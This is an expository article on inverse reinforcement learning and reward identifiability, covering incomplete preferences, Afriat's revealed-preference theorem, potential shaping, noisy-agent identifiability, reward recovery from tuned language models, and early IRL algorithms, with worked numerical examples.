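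Slightly improving one of the options can distinguish indifference from incompleteness. Suppose a graduate has two job offers, as a teacher in Lisbon and as an engineer in Oslo, and can't say which is better. The school then offers €100 a year more, which she prefers to its first offer. If she had been indifferent between the original offers, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid teaching job to the engineering job. If she still can't say which is better, she was not indifferent.

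Suppose a woman has to take one of two jobs, and an observer sees only which one she takes. If he treats every choice as a preference, he will conclude that she considered that job at least as good as the other, when she chose it only because she had to take one. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, cites Amartya Sen on this difference between choosing something and preferring it.

Her later choices could raise doubts about this reading. Suppose she refuses to swap whichever job she holds for the other. As an engineer she refuses even the better-paid teaching job, but as a teacher she is glad to get the rise. If every refusal showed that she ranks the job she holds at least as high as the one she refuses, she would rank teaching at least as high as engineering, and engineering at least as high as better-paid teaching. She would then rank teaching at least as high as better-paid teaching,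 but she prefers the better-paid job. So no complete and transitive ranking of the three jobs fits her choices.

However, a state-action reward fits these choices easily. Each original job could bring a reward of 1 per year and the better-paid one 1.01, with a penalty of 1 for changing profession. At γ = 0.9 the rise adds at most 0.1 in total, so it never outweighs the penalty. The same choices therefore fit both a person with incomplete preferences and a person with complete preferences who hates retraining, and the observer would have to ask her which she is.

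Incomplete preferences can also leave an agent worse off. If the graduate accepts any swap she has no preference against, she may leave the better-paid teaching job for engineering, and then leave engineering for the original teaching job, which pays less. She can avoid this by never accepting a job worse than one she has already given up. But then her answer to the same offer depends on which jobs she has had before, so no reward that depends only on her current job, the offer and her answer can make this rule uniquely optimal.

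### Utility without completeness

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't assume completeness. Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He thought that, like other axioms, it describes people inaccurately, but that it is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

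His approach keeps a single utility function but weakens its link to preference. If the agent prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), and if it is indifferent, the two are equal. The converse doesn't hold, because options that the agent cannot compare also get numbers. The engineering job might get 5 and the teaching job 4.9 without the graduate preferring either. An agent that maximises u never acts against its own preferences, but someone who knows only u can't tell which pairs of options the agent can compare. Aumann (1964) corrected another theorem in the paper, which was false as stated but holds if, for example, a finite number of linear functions define the preference order.

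Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep all the information by using a set U of utility functions instead of one. The agent likes lottery x at least as much as lottery y if and only if

E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U.

If some functions in U give x the higher expected utility and others give y the higher, the agent does not rank the two. It is indifferent only if every function gives them the same expected utility. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists whenever the space of prizes is compact, as any finite list of prizes is, and the preferences satisfy the usual axioms other than completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no break-even points, so their continuity axiom instead requires that if x is at least as good as y in every pair of a converging sequence, the same holds in the limit.

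Different sets U can represent the same preferences. Two sets do so exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after all the constant functions are added to each. Ng and Russell's set of rewards that make a policy optimal is also a convex cone containing the constants, so it is easy to confuse an agent who does not rank two options with an observer who does not know how the agent ranks them.

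The two columns of the three-room table illustrate both situations. An agent with incomplete preferences, whose set U contains both rewards, ranks two courses of action only where the columns agree, so it doesn't rank staying in A against going back and forth between A and B. An agent with complete preferences has just one reward, which could be any combination of the two. It normally ranks those two courses, but the observer doesn't know which way. Both agents go to C and stay there, since that is at least as good as the other courses in both columns.

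An experiment may not distinguish an agent with a single reward from one with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone locks the door between B and C, so that an agent starting in A must choose between staying there and moving to B for good. Under the first reward, staying is worth −10 and moving is worth −1. Under the second, staying is worth −1 and moving is worth −9.1. If the agent has a single reward, its choice reveals something about that reward. But an agent with incomplete preferences must also choose, and the observer will then discard some candidate rewards because of a choice that did not reflect a preference.

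### When a part determines the whole

If the agent's preferences are complete, the observer may be able to infer many of them from a few. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider an observer who knows only the agent's preferences over lotteries of trajectories that begin in one state, s₀. They stress that the agent's preferences are complete, but the observer has not seen the rest. They prove (Proposition B.1) that if the preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and additivity, the known preferences determine all preferences over lotteries of trajectories that begin in any state reachable from s₀.

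The proof is a subtraction. The known preferences determine a utility for every trajectory from s₀, up to scale, once the empty trajectory has utility 0. Let τ' lead from s₀ to s, and let τ lead on from s to s'. Under additivity, u(τ'·τ) = u(τ') + u(τ), so

u(τ) = u(τ'·τ) − u(τ').

For example, suppose a traveller assigns utility 2 to a train journey from home to a harbour town s, and utility 5 to the same journey followed by a ferry to an island s'. The ferry trip then has utility 3, so the observer knows how she would value it if she started in the harbour town, even though she has never compared trips that start there.

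Without additivity, subtraction no longer gives the ferry's value. Under memorylessness alone, the equation becomes 5 = 2 + m × u(ferry), where m > 0 is the unknown multiplier that the journey applies to the value of whatever follows. The ferry is worth 3 if m = 1, but 6 if m = 0.5. The observer still knows the order of all trips from the harbour, but can't compare them with trips from another town, because each route may have its own multiplier. With the vNM axioms alone, even the order of trips from the harbour may change when the journey there is left out.

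The subtraction requires a known multiplier. If the observer knows that m is a discount factor of 0.9, the ferry is worth 3/0.9, or about 3.33. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward recovered by IRL may capture an agent's preferences poorly unless the user is sure that those preferences satisfy the additivity axiom as well as the vNM axioms.

The proposition also requires much richer data than IRL does. The observer must know how the agent ranks every pair of lotteries over trips from home, including trips it would never take. Watching it leave home a thousand times and always take the train to the island doesn't reveal all of these rankings.

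### What a shopper's purchases reveal

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved an exact result about what choices alone can establish. He considered a finite record of purchases, listing each day's prices and the basket the shopper bought. A utility function explains the record if, on each day, no basket she could have afforded has a higher utility than the one she bought.

Afriat required the utility function to be non-satiated, meaning that arbitrarily close to any basket there is a better one. A shopper who maximises such a function spends all her money. If she buys x when y would have cost no more, x is at least as good as y, and if y would have cost less, x is strictly better. Afriat's theorem is that some non-satiated utility function explains the record if and only if no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict one leads back to the basket where it started.

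Two shoppers illustrate the condition. In week 1 an apple costs £1 and a loaf £2, and in week 2 the prices are swapped.

| | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Spent each week | Cost of her other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shopper | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £10 | £8 |
| Second shopper | 4 apples, 2 loaves | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £8 | £10 |

The first shopper fails because each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had £2 left, so her choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other. The second shopper passes because she could not afford the other week's basket in either week, so she revealed no comparison between the two.

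Passing the test doesn't make the utility function unique. If a is the number of apples and b is the number of loaves, the utility ab explains both of the second shopper's purchases and makes her two baskets equally good. The smaller of a + 2b − 7 and 2a + b − 8 also explains them, but gives the first basket a utility of 1 and the second 0. Swapping the 7 and the 8 produces another function that fits, and it makes the second basket better. These functions differ in more than scale, since they rank the baskets she bought differently.

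Afriat also proved that if any non-satiated utility function explains a finite record of purchases, a continuous, increasing and concave one does too. Concavity implies diminishing returns, so no such record can refute diminishing returns without also refuting utility maximisation.

The ban on satiation resembles the ban on constant rewards in IRL. If satiation were allowed, a constant utility function would explain both shoppers, just as a constant reward explains every policy. But Afriat's ban also excludes some functions that aren't constant. For example, suppose the first shopper gets utility 1 from each basket she bought and 0 from every other. This function explains her contradictory purchases, because no basket has a utility above 1. It is analogous to the indicator reward, which rewards an agent for following its own policy. Non-satiation excludes it because no basket close to one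 she bought is any better.

Even when constant rewards are excluded, every deterministic policy is still optimal for some state-action reward. One example is the indicator reward, which is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. Afriat's test can show that a shopper's purchases are inconsistent, but it needs at least two purchases at different prices, because a single purchase has nothing to be inconsistent with. A change of prices gives the shopper a new set of options, much as a change of environment does for an agent.

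### Inferring beliefs instead of rewards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) instead took the rewards as given and asked when an agent's preferences determine what it believes about its environment.

In the simplest setting, an agent decides whether to accept contracts. A contract x pays an amount x_i if event i happens, and x_i may be negative. The agent must have an opinion on every possible contract, which is a version of completeness. It accepts x exactly when it would reject the opposite contract, −x. It also accepts sums and multiples of contracts it accepts, accepts any contract that can't lose money, and refuses any that is certain to. Under these conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities p_i such that the agent accepts x when Σ p_i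 x_i > 0 and refuses it when the sum is negative. Geometrically, the acceptable contracts fill one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the probabilities give the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

For example, suppose an agent will bet £1 on rain only if it stands to win more than £3. Its probability of rain is then 0.25, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Sunehag and Hutter call such probabilities implicit, because the agent may be a dog or a list of rules that doesn't calculate with probabilities. They extend the result to sequences of actions that affect the environment.

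Completeness of preferences matters for probabilities as it does for utilities. An agent with a single task may have no exact probabilities. In one example, someone choosing between two equally good and equally expensive pizza companies needs only to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time. She would place the same order whether she put the chance that this company is the more punctual one at 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

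Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the axioms and get a collection of sets of probabilities instead of a single set. Their "rational optimist" accepts a contract if its expected payment is positive under at least one member of the collection. If the members put the chance of rain at 0.2 and 0.3, the optimist accepts both a contract that pays £3 for rain and costs £1 otherwise, and the opposite contract. Sunehag and Hutter allow this because an agent in an unknown environment has to take risks to learn. The collection comes from dropping the rule that an agent which accepts one side of a bet must reject the other. It doesn't come from incompleteness, as it does in Dubra and colleagues' theorem, because the optimist still decides about every contract.

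The 2011 paper doesn't mention IRL, and neither paper cites Ng and Russell, but the inference is the reverse of theirs. Ng and Russell assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and look for the reward, while Sunehag and Hutter assume the reward and look for the probabilities. If both are unknown, they can't be separated even with complete preferences over contracts. An agent that thinks rain has probability 0.25 and values a pound equally in all weathers accepts the same contracts as one that thinks rain has probability 0.5 and values a pound only a third as much when it rains. IRL avoids the problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct. If they are wrong, the observer will attribute the agent's mistakes to its reward function.

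## How do reward functions that fit the same behaviour differ, and when does it matter?

Even an observer who is right about the agent's beliefs will find many reward functions that fit its behaviour. Some of these lead to the same choices in every environment, while others lead to opposite choices as soon as the environment changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify the differences by which changes to a reward function leave a given kind of data unchanged. They assume unlimited data, so watching the agent for longer would not resolve the ambiguity that remains in their results.

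### Scale and constants

Rewards that differ only by a positive factor or an added constant have the same optimal policies, as in Ng and Russell's cone.

Adding a constant to the reward at each step is sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long it receives the constant. Suppose the house has an exit, and the agent gets zero forever after leaving. An agent that gets −1 per step in every room leaves at once, but adding 2 to the reward in every room, so that it gets +1 per step, makes it stay forever.

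### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a more surprising result. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that this change, potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment.

The proof adds up the extra payments along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …. After n steps, their discounted total is

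[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values. The return of every endless trajectory from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). Since this change is the same for all policies, their ranking from s₀ stays the same, including which policies are optimal.

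Adding a constant is the special case where Φ is the same in every state. If the process can end, Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero in the final state, which is why adding a constant can change behaviour in the house with an exit.

In the two-room house with γ = 0.9, the reward R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 and the potential Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 give a shaped reward of 9 for moving from A to B, −9 for moving from B to A, and 0 for staying in either room. Under the original reward, an agent is rewarded for being in B. Under the shaped reward, it is rewarded for arriving there and penalised for leaving. In both cases the agent goes to B and stays, and stepping out of B and coming straight back lowers its discounted return by 0.9.

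The two agents would rather start in different rooms. The first values A at 9 and B at 10, while the second values A at 9 and B at 0. An observer can't learn this from their choices, because an agent choosing an action compares only futures that begin in its current room.

### Redistribution over next states

If the reward depends on the next state, only its average over next states affects the value of an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as 101 and −99, so the agent behaves the same way with either pair. A transition that can't happen in the environment can have any reward without affecting behaviour.

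Skalse and colleagues call this next-state redistribution. It doesn't arise for rewards of the form R(s) or R(s, a), which give every outcome of an action the same reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these simpler forms hide important structure, most visibly when the transition probabilities change.

### Slack on actions not taken

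Suppose a commuter always takes the 8:05 train. She would do this whether the 8:20 made her slightly late or got her fired. An exactly optimal agent never takes an inferior action, so an observer learns that an action the agent never takes is no better than the one it takes, but not how much worse it is. In Metelli and colleagues' formula for the feasible reward set, the penalty for such an action can be any non-negative number.

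Skalse and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action it never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones it takes. This excludes the constant reward as an explanation of "go to B", because an indifferent agent would also sometimes stay in A. The behaviour still doesn't determine the sizes of the penalties.

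If the observer has only trajectories from an optimal agent, the rewards in states the agent never visits are unconstrained, except that they must not make it worthwhile to go there.

### Comparisons that detect shaping

Shaping changes the return of an endless trajectory only by adding −Φ(s₀). This term is the same for all trajectories that start in the same state, so it doesn't affect which of them is better. An observer who knows only how the agent chooses between trajectories from a given start, or even between lotteries over them, therefore can't detect shaping.

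Over a finite piece of behaviour, shaping changes the return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the piece begins and ends. For example, the one-step pieces "move from A to B" and "stay in B" have returns of 0 and 1 under the original reward, so the second is better, but 9 and 0 under the shaped reward, so the first is better. An agent with complete preferences over finite trajectories ranks these two pieces, and its ranking rules out one of the two rewards. The reward in Bowling and colleagues' theorem is unique up to scale for the same reason, since their agent can compare a single transition with the empty history.

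People who compare short clips of behaviour provide this kind of evidence only if they judge just what happens within each clip. Suppose someone whose reward function is the original one compares "move from A to B" with "stay in A", which both have a reward of 0. If she also counts the value of ending in B, she will prefer the first clip, and her answer will fit the shaped reward better than the original.

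Comparisons also differ in whether they reveal the sizes of rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who judges clips with noise, preferring clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

exp(βG₁) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)],

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted totals of the clips and β is a known positive number. If β = 1 and she prefers one step in B to an empty clip 73 per cent of the time, the reward for that step is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With enough answers, the observer can read off the reward of every possible transition this way, including its scale and zero point.

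A person who never makes a mistake when ranking clips can be less informative than one who sometimes does. If each clip is a single meal and a diner ranks fish above pasta and pasta above soup, her ranking doesn't settle whether she should order pasta or let a coin decide between fish and soup. So even a complete and faultless ranking of clips may not be enough to find the optimal policy when outcomes are random. Mistakes would have helped because their frequency depends on how much she prefers one meal to another.

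### What a noisy agent reveals

The same applies to behaviour. An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions, and takes them less often the more they cost, gives the observer a measure of the penalties. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much it gives away if the agent is entropy-regularised, with an entropy bonus of λH(π), where λ is the 1/β of the earlier formula. Such an agent takes each action with probability

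π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ),

where V and Q include future bonuses. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s),

so that

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Every reward that fits the policy therefore has this form, where V is the agent's own value function. The theorem adds that the observer can put any function v in its place. For a given v, define R by the formula. The agent's value function must satisfy

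V(s) = λ log Σ exp([R(s, a) + γE[V(s')]]/λ),

where the sum runs over actions. If V = v, the inner bracket equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The right-hand side is then v(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v is a solution.

It is also the only solution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that changing V by at most d in each state changes the right-hand side by at most γd. If the largest difference between two solutions is d, then d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d = 0. The agent's value function is therefore v, and its policy is π.

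The result closely resembles Metelli and colleagues' formula for an exactly optimal agent, but the known number λ log π(a | s) replaces the unknown penalty, so only v is free. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value of v for each state.

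Suppose the agent in the two-room house chooses "switch" in A and "stay" in B, each with probability 0.8, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The natural logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.22 and −1.61. Each row of the table gives a reward function that produces exactly these probabilities.

| v(A), v(B) | R(A, switch) | R(A, stay) | R(B, stay) | R(B, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
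| 0, 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 | 8.39 |
| 16.09, 17.63 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

In the second row, leaving A brings 7.61 points less than staying. The agent still leaves four times out of five, because being in B is worth 10, or 9 after discounting. In the first row, the future is worth nothing, so the immediate rewards alone explain the agent's choices. The observer can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to.

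The third row is a state-only reward, meaning that it depends only on the room. If the observer knows this, they can infer from the noisy agent's behaviour that B is better by 1.54. From an exactly optimal agent that goes to B, they could infer only that R(B) ≥ R(A). The state-only assumption can also be wrong. If the agent still left A with probability 0.8 but stayed in B with probability 0.7, no state-only reward would fit, because such a reward requires the odds of heading for B to be the same in both rooms.

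These sizes are relative to λ. An agent with twice the rewards and twice the λ behaves identically, so an observer who doesn't know λ can't determine the scale of the rewards. The inference also depends on the assumed form of the noise, though Skalse and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a second common model, in which the agent computes the values of optimal behaviour and then chooses noisily between actions. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s, so it doesn't change the differences between actions' Q-values, which determine the action probabilities in both models.

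Economists had this result first. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who studied people whose options receive small random shocks each period that only the person sees. For a standard distribution of shocks, the choice probabilities match those of the entropy-regularised agent. Therefore, no amount of behaviour can show whether an agent varies its choices for their own sake or reacts to circumstances the observer can't see.

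More data helps only with the part of the reward that is identifiable. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, for noisy agents that act for a fixed number of steps. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a linear subspace that doesn't depend on the true weights. For example, if there are two rooms with one weight each, adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change the behaviour. In directions outside this subspace, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cut the error to about a tenth.

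### What each kind of data leaves open

The table gives the main results from Skalse and colleagues for rewards that may depend on the next state. These results hold when the observer knows how noisy the agent or the judge is.

| Data | How rewards that fit the data can differ |
|---|---|
| All the optimal policies | Potential shaping, next-state redistribution, and the sizes of the penalties on other actions |
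| A noisy policy | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from the starting states | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Preferences over lotteries of the same trajectories | As in the row above, and scale |
| Noisy comparisons of finite pieces of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
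| Faultless comparisons of finite pieces | The rewards of impossible transitions, scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the order and signs of the one-step rewards |

In the first row, scale needs no separate mention, because multiplying a reward by a positive number just rescales its values and penalties.

The condition on starting states in the third row comes from the leftover term −Φ(s₀). Comparing trajectories that start in A with trajectories that start in B reveals any difference between Φ(A) and Φ(B). The potentials of all the other states remain free.

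### Rewards inferred from a language model

Companies often tune a language model by training it to produce replies that score highly on a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model is itself a program that people's comparisons of replies have trained. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward from the replies alone, by comparing the tuned model with the original. They assume that for a prompt x and a reply τ,

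π_tuned(τ | x) = π_original(τ | x) exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x),

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, τ) = β log[π_tuned(τ | x)/π_original(τ | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the reply. If someone adds 100 to the reward of every reply to one prompt, Z(x) changes to compensate and the tuned model behaves as before. So the equations determine the reward only up to one constant per prompt. These constants correspond to Cao and colleagues' free function v, with prompts as the states. The term for the next state is missing because the process ends with the reply.

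For example, let β = 1, and suppose tuning raises the probability of one reply from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of another reply to the same prompt from 0.2 to 0.1. The first reply's reward is then 1.39 higher than the second's. But the observer can't tell whether the best reply to a medical question had a higher reward than the best reply to a request for a joke.

Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the tuned model's reply from a set of replies to the same prompt, a task that doesn't depend on the constants either. They tested the method on models tuned with five known reward models and report rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between the recovered and true scores. They acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and they aim for one that explains the effect of tuning, without claiming to recover the original. Where the recovered scores for different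 prompts agree with the true ones, the agreement must come from how the network generalises, since the training task gives no information about how the constants relate.

If each word counts as a separate action, more reward functions fit the same behaviour, because the states are then partial replies and each has its own free value v. The intermediate values cancel when the rewards for a complete reply are added up, so the total is still determined up to a constant for the prompt, but the observer can't tell how it is divided among the words.

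### When the environment changes

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants a machine to do the same task in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues count a kind of data as good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that fit the data also give the same result for that purpose. By this test, every kind of data in the table is good enough for computing an optimal policy in the original environment, except faultless comparisons of finite pieces, as the diner's coin toss showed. Cao and colleagues point out that the standard is higher for predicting behaviour in a changed environment, and cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does.

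Rewards that fit the same behaviour can value the actions not taken differently, and this alone can make a machine that follows the inferred reward choose badly. Suppose a house has three rooms, A, B and C, with a door between every pair, and the agent can go to any room or stay where it is. The state-only rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 1, −5) both send it to B from everywhere, and it stays there. If someone locks B, the agent should go to C under the first reward and to A under the second. Suppose the second reward is the true one and the observer has inferred the first. A machine that starts in A then goes to C and stays there, losing 45 points at γ = 0.9, while staying in A would lose none. In the opposite case, the machine stays in A and misses a smaller gain of 8.1 points.

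If the agent had been noisy, its occasional visits to the second-best room would have shown the observer how it would behave if the best one were closed. With λ = 1 and B still open, a noisy agent goes to C on 39 per cent of its moves under the first reward and on 0.3 per cent under the second.

Noise doesn't remove shaping, though, and shaping can do harm in a way that isn't obvious from the 1999 theorem, which holds in every environment. The theorem is about a bonus of γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state that the agent actually reaches. An observer who works with state-action rewards has to replace Φ(s') by its average under the transition probabilities of the environment where the observations took place. In that environment the replacement makes no difference. After the probabilities change, the reward still contains the old average, and each step leaves a remainder of

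γ(E_old[Φ(s')] − E_new[Φ(s')]),

which no longer cancels along the trajectory.

For example, in the rewired two-room house, "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. As a state-action reward, the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10 is 9 for "switch" in A, −9 for "switch" in B, and 0 for "stay" in either room. An agent in A can therefore press "switch" forever and collect 9 points a step without ever reaching B. An agent that starts in B presses "stay", moves to A and does the same. By the original reward, the agent earns 0 if it starts in A and 1 if it starts in B, when it could have earned 9 and 10. If the observer had instead written the shaped reward as 9 for actually moving from A to B and −9 for moving back, the agent would go to B in both houses.

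A different potential can give the right result by luck. With Φ(B) = −10, the state-action reward for "switch" in B is 11. Since that button now keeps the agent in B, the agent goes to B and stays. But this reward fails if the wiring is unchanged and the discount factor drops to 0.5. The agent then leaves B to collect the reward of 11 and never returns, because the reward for going back is −9. Behaviour in the old house at γ = 0.9 cannot distinguish the two potentials.

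Setting v = 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula gives another extreme case, λ log π(a | s), which is the policy written as a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the observer considers only rewards of this form, a standard method of IRL becomes equivalent to fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood. Like the indicator reward, this reward doesn't transfer. In the rewired house, the noisy agent would still press "switch" in A four times out of five.

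Defining rewards on transitions avoids the remainder that shaping leaves, but it allows next-state redistribution again. Skalse and colleagues prove that this redistribution alone can prevent a reward from transferring, however small the change in the environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with probability one half each, and its true reward is always 0. A reward of 500 for the first outcome and −500 for the second also averages 0, so it fits the same behaviour. If the probabilities change to 0.51 and 0.49, the average becomes 10. By replacing 500 with another number, the observer can produce any average, separately for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The result applies to anything that depends on the reward only through its Q-function, including optimal and noisy policies.

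## What can single out one reward function?

A designer who wants to train a machine on an inferred reward needs one function, but the behaviour observed in a single environment fits a set of them. She can pick one by a rule or narrow the set by watching the agent in other environments. She can also plan with every reward function in the set.

### The reward with the widest margin

Ng and Russell chose the reward under which departing from the policy costs the most. In each state they took the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, and they added up these gaps. They also wanted simple rewards, so they subtracted λ times the L1 norm of R, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With a1 again standing for the policy's action in every state, their linear programme is to maximise

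Σ_s { min over a ≠ a1 of (P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R } − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a1, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s.

Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The true gap in Q-values is γ times the expression in the curly brackets, but leaving out γ only rescales λ. The first constraint is the inequality from their theorem. The second is necessary because doubling R doubles the objective, so without a bound there may be no largest value, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also point out. The minimum and the absolute values aren't linear, but the standard solution is to replace them with two extra variables for each state s. The variable m_s can't exceed any of the gaps in that state, and u_s can't be less than R(s) or −R(s). The programme then maximises Σ m_s − λ Σ u_s.

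In the row of three rooms where the agent always goes right, the three gaps add up to −2R(A) − 1.8R(B) + 3.8R(C) when γ = 0.9. With R_max = 1, the solution depends on λ as follows.

| λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell suggested setting λ just below the value at which the zero reward becomes the solution, which here gives a reward of 1 for being in C and 0 elsewhere. The data supply only the inequalities, and the rule selects this reward from those that satisfy them. An agent with the reward (−2, −10, 0) also always goes right, so the programme would return (0, 0, 1) for that agent too. If someone then locked the door between B and C, the agent would stay in A to avoid B, but a machine with the selected reward would be indifferent between A and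 B. Amin and Singh describe all such selection rules as heuristics.

### Features, samples and the first experiments

A separate reward for each state is impractical when there are very many states, so Ng and Russell's second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

Values add up in the same way as rewards. If V_i is the policy's value function when φ_i is the reward, then V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d. The unknowns are now the d weights, and the programme stays linear. There is still one set of inequalities per state, so the algorithm imposes them only at a sample of states. If the features are too crude, there may be no weights that satisfy all the inequalities, so the programme allows violations but counts them double in the objective.

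The third algorithm needs only trajectories and a simulator. As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm starts with a random policy and uses many runs to estimate the value of that policy and the expert's. A linear programme then chooses the reward weights that put the expert's value furthest above the alternative's. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, which is added to the alternatives, and the cycle repeats. Brown University's slides call this algorithm "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

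Ng and Russell tried each algorithm on a small problem. In the first problem, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, where the run ends. At each step it chooses one of the four compass directions, but has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction instead. Only the goal square has a reward. The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities.

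The second problem was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. This reward would be degenerate if the process never ended, but here the car can end it sooner by driving well. The state consists of position and velocity, but Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on position. They represented it as a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves and imposed the inequalities at about 5,000 states.

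The third problem was a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each move covered a distance of 0.2 plus noise. The true reward was 1 in the corner where both coordinates were at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Here the algorithm received only trajectories.

Plots reproduced in The Gradient show that the recovered grid reward became simpler as λ grew. Shaz-5 repeated all three experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. On the grid, the recovered reward was close to the true one. For the car, it had the right structure, and for the continuous grid, the solutions were reasonable.

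These results are encouraging, but two of the three true rewards are zero everywhere except in one place, which is the kind of reward an L1 penalty selects. Amin and Singh later tested the rule on a harder task, a 10 × 10 grid with walls in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0, with γ = 0.8. They applied the rule to the agent's full policy in a single maze, trying 100 random mazes and ten values of λ. Even with the best combination, the largest error in any square averaged more than 5. An agent that can reach a reward of 10 doesn't go far out of its way for a reward of 1, so its policy contains little information about the smaller rewards.

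### Matching the expert without finding its reward

Abbeel and Ng avoid the choice among rewards by asking only for a policy as good as the expert's. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w*·φ(s), with each feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The value of a policy is then w*·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

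is the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature. If two policies have feature expectations within ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε, whatever the true weights are. So it is enough to match the expert's feature expectations, which the observer can estimate by averaging over trajectories.

For example, let the features in the two-room house be "in A" and "in B", and let the expert start in A, leave it with probability 1/11 at each step, and then stay in B. With γ = 0.9, the expert's feature expectations are (5.5, 4.5). Going straight to B gives (1, 9), and staying in A gives (10, 0). A machine that tosses a fair coin at the start and follows one of these two policies for good also averages (5.5, 4.5), so on average it earns the same as the expert under every state-only reward. This works without identifying which room the expert prefers. But if the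 expert prefers B, its slowness to leave A lowers the machine's return as much as its own, because the method aims only to match the expert.

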